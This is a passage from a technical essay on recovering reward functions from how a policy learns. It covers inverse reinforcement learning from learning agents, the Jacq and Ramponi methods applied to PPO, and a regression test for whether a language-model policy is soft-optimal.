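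Any method that compares a trained model with its baseline recovers whatever training changed, regardless of the reason. In the earlier example, "therefore" became more common because right answers tended to contain it. An observer whose features include that word but not correctness will infer a reward for the word. With random rewards, clipping would lead the observer to make a similar error and infer a reward for text that the base model already favoured. Running the method on a model trained with random rewards would be a useful control.

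### Modelling the learner

The alternative is to model how the policy learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from an agent's actions without seeing its rewards, assuming only that the agent is *no-regret*. This means that the agent's average shortfall against the best policy goes to zero.

In a one-state problem, an observer can find the best action by guessing that it is the agent's latest one. If the agent's total shortfall after T steps is at most f(T), the observer's is at most 1 + f(T). But no method is guaranteed to learn the sizes of the rewards, and for some agents the error never shrinks however long the observer watches. For example, an agent that always picks the better of two actions behaves identically whether their rewards differ by 1 or by 0.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that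 the observer is guaranteed to learn the sizes by counting how often the agent takes each action if the agent converges to a Boltzmann-rational policy with a fixed β.

PPO without an entropy bonus aims at a deterministic policy, so it is closer to the first case. But we also know something about how PPO learns, beyond the fact that it eventually does well. Under the plain-gradient rule z + sinh z = DT, where z is the log-odds, D is the gap and T is the training time, an observer who knows T and that the starting odds were even can recover the correct gaps of 1.0 and 0.10 from log-odds of 7.59 and 5.24. The probabilities therefore contained the information needed to find the gaps, but the softmax formula was the wrong way to extract it.

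Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, do this for an agent that makes *soft policy improvements*. In each one, the new policy π₂ is proportional to exp(Q_soft/τ), where Q_soft belongs to the old policy π₁. Taking logarithms gives

τ log π₂(a | s) = Q_soft(s, a) + a constant for the state

Substituting this into the recursion for soft values gives a reward in terms of the two policies:

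r(s, a) = τ log π₂(a | s) + τγ × the expected KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) in the next state

This equals the true reward up to potential shaping. In the ten-actions example, suppose π₁ is uniform and π₂ is its soft improvement. The formula gives −0.01 for L and −0.23 for any of the ten actions after it, a total of −0.24. It gives −0.24 for R and 0 for the single action after it, so both paths have the same total, as they should.

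Real agents rarely learn this way, so Jacq and colleagues also applied the method to PPO. As PPO trained four simulated robots, they collected 2,048 state-action pairs from each policy they observed. A second PPO agent then started from a copy of the last observed policy and trained on the recovered reward. On a scale where the first observed policy scores 0 and the last scores 1, the second agent scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper. They suspect that Hopper failed because the robot often fell over early in training and the method wrongly identified lying on the ground as a goal.

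Three of the four recovered rewards were therefore good enough to improve on the agent they were recovered from, even though PPO doesn't make soft policy improvements. A reward only has to be roughly right about which behavior is better to produce such an improvement, so the scores are weak evidence about whether its magnitudes were right.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) instead assumes that the agent follows the gradient of its expected return. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each change in the policy's parameters is a linear function of the weights. The observer can then find the weights by least squares, without assuming that action probabilities are a softmax of values. When the observer sees only actions, the method first estimates the policy parameters at each stage by imitation, then estimates the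 learning rates and weights together.

In a grid world with five regions, this method recovered the reward weights of four kinds of learner, including two that used soft updates. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the policy-gradient learner. With PPO learners, Ramponi and colleagues found usable rewards for Reacher and Hopper, though learning was slower with the Reacher reward. They gave the observer a good deal of help. On Hopper, for example, they used only two features, the distance moved and the size of the action, so the main unknown was the balance between them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), the reward can be a neural network, and the experiments are on simple motion-planning problems.

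For language models, comparing a base model with its trained version treats the whole of training as one soft improvement. Developers who keep intermediate checkpoints could use the more detailed approach. But if training discards the size of a reward, which can happen when the program standardises advantages, no method can recover it from the probabilities.

### A test for soft-optimality

Anyone who can estimate a policy's action-values can test for a softmax link between value and probability instead of assuming one. At the fixed point of a one-step entropy bonus, log-probability rises linearly with Q in each state, with slope 1/τ. To check for this, they can choose a range of states and several actions in each, including rare ones, and estimate each Q by forcing the action, running the policy from there many times and averaging the returns. They can then regress log-probability on Q separately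 in each state. If training counted future entropy as reward, the regression needs soft action-values instead. If training used a KL penalty, the reference policy's log-probability has to be subtracted first, and Q has to include future penalties if they were part of the return.

If the policy has reached its target, the points in each state lie on a straight line. Testing this requires at least three actions, because any two points lie on a line. The slope should also be the same 1/τ in every state, although with GRPO it should instead vary between prompts as the normalisation implies. It should stay the same at later checkpoints and with other random seeds, and preferably with other starting policies.

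The last check matters because an unfinished policy can pass the others. A natural-gradient policy in a one-step problem can do so throughout training, while its slope is still changing. The table shows the log-odds divided by the reward gap at T = 1,000 for the two-action problems:

| Reward gap | Plain gradient, no bonus | Plain gradient, τ = 0.01 | Natural gradient, no bonus | Soft-optimal, τ = 0.01 |
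|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 269 | 99 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 132 | 88 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 52 | 47 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 1,000 | 100 |

Someone testing a policy trained with the plain policy gradient and an entropy bonus might conclude that it was soft-optimal if they looked only at states where the actions are about equally good. They would conclude that it was far from soft-optimal if they looked only at states where one action is clearly better.

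The test needs very accurate Q-values. At τ = 0.01, a gap of 0.03 between two actions' Q-values means log-odds of 3, so the error in each Q should be no more than about 0.003. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds half the time, that takes about 28,000 continuations for each action. Noise in Q also flattens the regression of log-probability on Q, which makes τ look too large. For a language model it is better to regress Q on log-probability, which gives a slope of τ, because the log-probabilities are known almost exactly.

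Jacq and colleagues' formula could be adapted to policies that are still training by regressing the log-probabilities after an update on the soft action-values of the policy before it. A straight line with slope 1/τ would mean that the update was a soft policy improvement, even if training was far from finished.

It is unclear whether anyone has published the full regression test for a PPO policy, but earlier results cover parts of it. When Cui and colleagues treated whole answers as actions, they found a positive covariance, which means that the average slope had the right sign. The temperature experiment in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* suggests that the slope has the wrong sign at the most uncertain tokens. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues' comparison with a known soft-optimal policy is the closest to the full test, but they used a version of PPO that they had designed to reach that policy.
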